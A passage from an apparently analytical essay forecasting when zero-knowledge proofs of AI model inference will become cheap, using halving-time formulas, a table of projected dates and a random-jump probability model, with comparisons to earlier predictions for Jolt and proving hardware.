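1. For each processor step of the original program, the prover would have to hash about 200 bytes. Hashing takes about 70 steps per byte, or 14,000 steps in total.
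2. Encoding the data before hashing takes about as long, which brings the total to about 30,000.
3. The field arithmetic in the sumchecks would probably take longer still, so the essay guessed about 50,000 overall.

About 18 months earlier, the same writer had offered a million as an optimistic guess. The essay attributed most of the 20-fold improvement to designs that commit to less data, and the rest to better commitment schemes.

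The estimate of 50,000 cycles per step was somewhat optimistic. Jolt's later speed works out to about 96,000 core cycles per step, roughly twice the estimate. Before the sixfold speed-up that a16z crypto announced, the same calculation gives nearly 600,000. The comparison is rough because the estimate is for a prover on a simple processor, while a real core can do several operations per cycle, and counting those would make the estimate look more optimistic. An expert who knew the design well therefore predicted roughly where the software would end up, but the first versions were about ten times slower than predicted, and getting closer took further new ideas.

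Predictions about new chips were less accurate, since Fabric and Cysic both fell behind schedule. In this small set of predictions, software either arrived early or needed more work to reach its expected speed. That is one more reason to base a forecast for AI proofs on improvements in software rather than new chips.

### How many halvings to reach 10?

A simple formula turns a rate of improvement into a date. If the overhead is now A, the target is B, and the overhead halves every H years, reaching the target takes

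H × log<sub>2</sub>(A/B) years.

Reducing the overhead from 80 to 10 takes three halvings, or between 2.8 and 3.2 across the range of 72 to 94 that Help Net Security gives for FlashProve. Reducing it from 80 to 0.1, so that proving every reply adds only 10% to the provider's computation, takes 9.6 halvings.

The starting point matters more when a request can't wait to be batched with others. According to the proving time that *Maverick* cites, FlashProve uses more than six times as much GPU time per request when it proves one alone as when it proves a full batch. That raises the overhead to about 500, so reaching 10 would take 5.7 halvings. The table counts from November 2026.

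| Change in overhead | Halving every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 80 to 10, proved in batches | 2028 | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 |
| From 500 to 10, proved alone | 2029 | 2032 | 2038 | 2043 |
| From 80 to 0.1, proved in batches | 2031 | 2036 | 2046 | 2055 |

All these overheads are relative to prefill, so a request with a long reply starts much closer to 10.

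#### Which column fits the record

Between zkLLM in April 2024 and the provers of late 2026, the overhead fell by a factor of 2.5 to 4.5 a year, halving every five and a half to nine months. Proving times fell at a similar rate. Solberg finds that Sable proves 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Over the 31 months between them, that means proving time halved every five to six months, or every seven to nine months if the gain from the newer GPU is excluded.

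A different starting point would give a very different rate. FlashProve's 5,000-fold lead over VerInf equals more than twelve halvings, but this comparison of two systems is not a sound basis for projecting future progress.

The record therefore supports the first two columns, but it rests on one large improvement after two years of almost none. A halving time of two or three years would be much longer than the average so far, but progress could be that slow while teams only tune existing designs. Solberg's cost model suggests that tuning could make Sable about 2.5 times faster for a 4,096-token text, which is 1.3 halvings. To get faster than that, the prover would need a better protocol.

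For language models, Buterin's forecast would come true by the end of 2030 even if the overhead took nearly twice as long to halve as it did at the slow end of the recent range.

#### What would break the formula

Serving gets faster too, and that slows the fall in the ratio. If the GPU time for proving halves every P months and the GPU time for serving halves every S months, the overhead halves every

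1 / (1/P − 1/S) months.

With P = 9 and S = 18, the overhead halves every 18 months, so going from 80 to 10 takes four and a half years, until spring 2031. If serving improves as fast as proving, the overhead never falls, however much proving improves. A move to new GPUs can raise it. By the earlier estimate from peak speeds, running today's provers and models on NVIDIA's Rubin would increase the overhead from 80 to between 110 and 360, which would add between half a halving and two halvings to the three needed to get from 80 to 10.

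A provider that reruns the model to make a later proof can't reach the overhead of 0.1 in the last row of the table, because the rerun alone adds an overhead of about 1 relative to prefill. To reach 0.1, the provider would have to save the intermediate values while serving the model, and saving them uses part of the 10%.

AI could shorten the halving time. If contributions like Claude's to FlashProve become routine, new protocols might appear more often than when a few specialists had to find each one.

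The formula's smooth decline is its least realistic feature, because progress has come in jumps. Rothblum reports that Flock, an example from outside AI, proves the hash function SHA-256 about 8.4 times as fast as the previous best prover, which is three halvings of the proving time at once. On another hash function, Keccak, it was only about 1.8 times as fast as the best earlier prover on a single core.

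A forecast based on jumps gives a probability instead of a date. Suppose only an eightfold jump can bring the overhead from 80 to 10, and such jumps arrive at random, once every Y years on average. The chance of at least one jump in t years is then 1 − e<sup>−t/Y</sup>. By the end of 2030, that chance would be about 81% if jumps came every two and a half years, 56% if every five, and 34% if every ten. Proofs for large language models have had one jump of at least that size since 2024, which fits the first rate best but doesn't rule out the other two.
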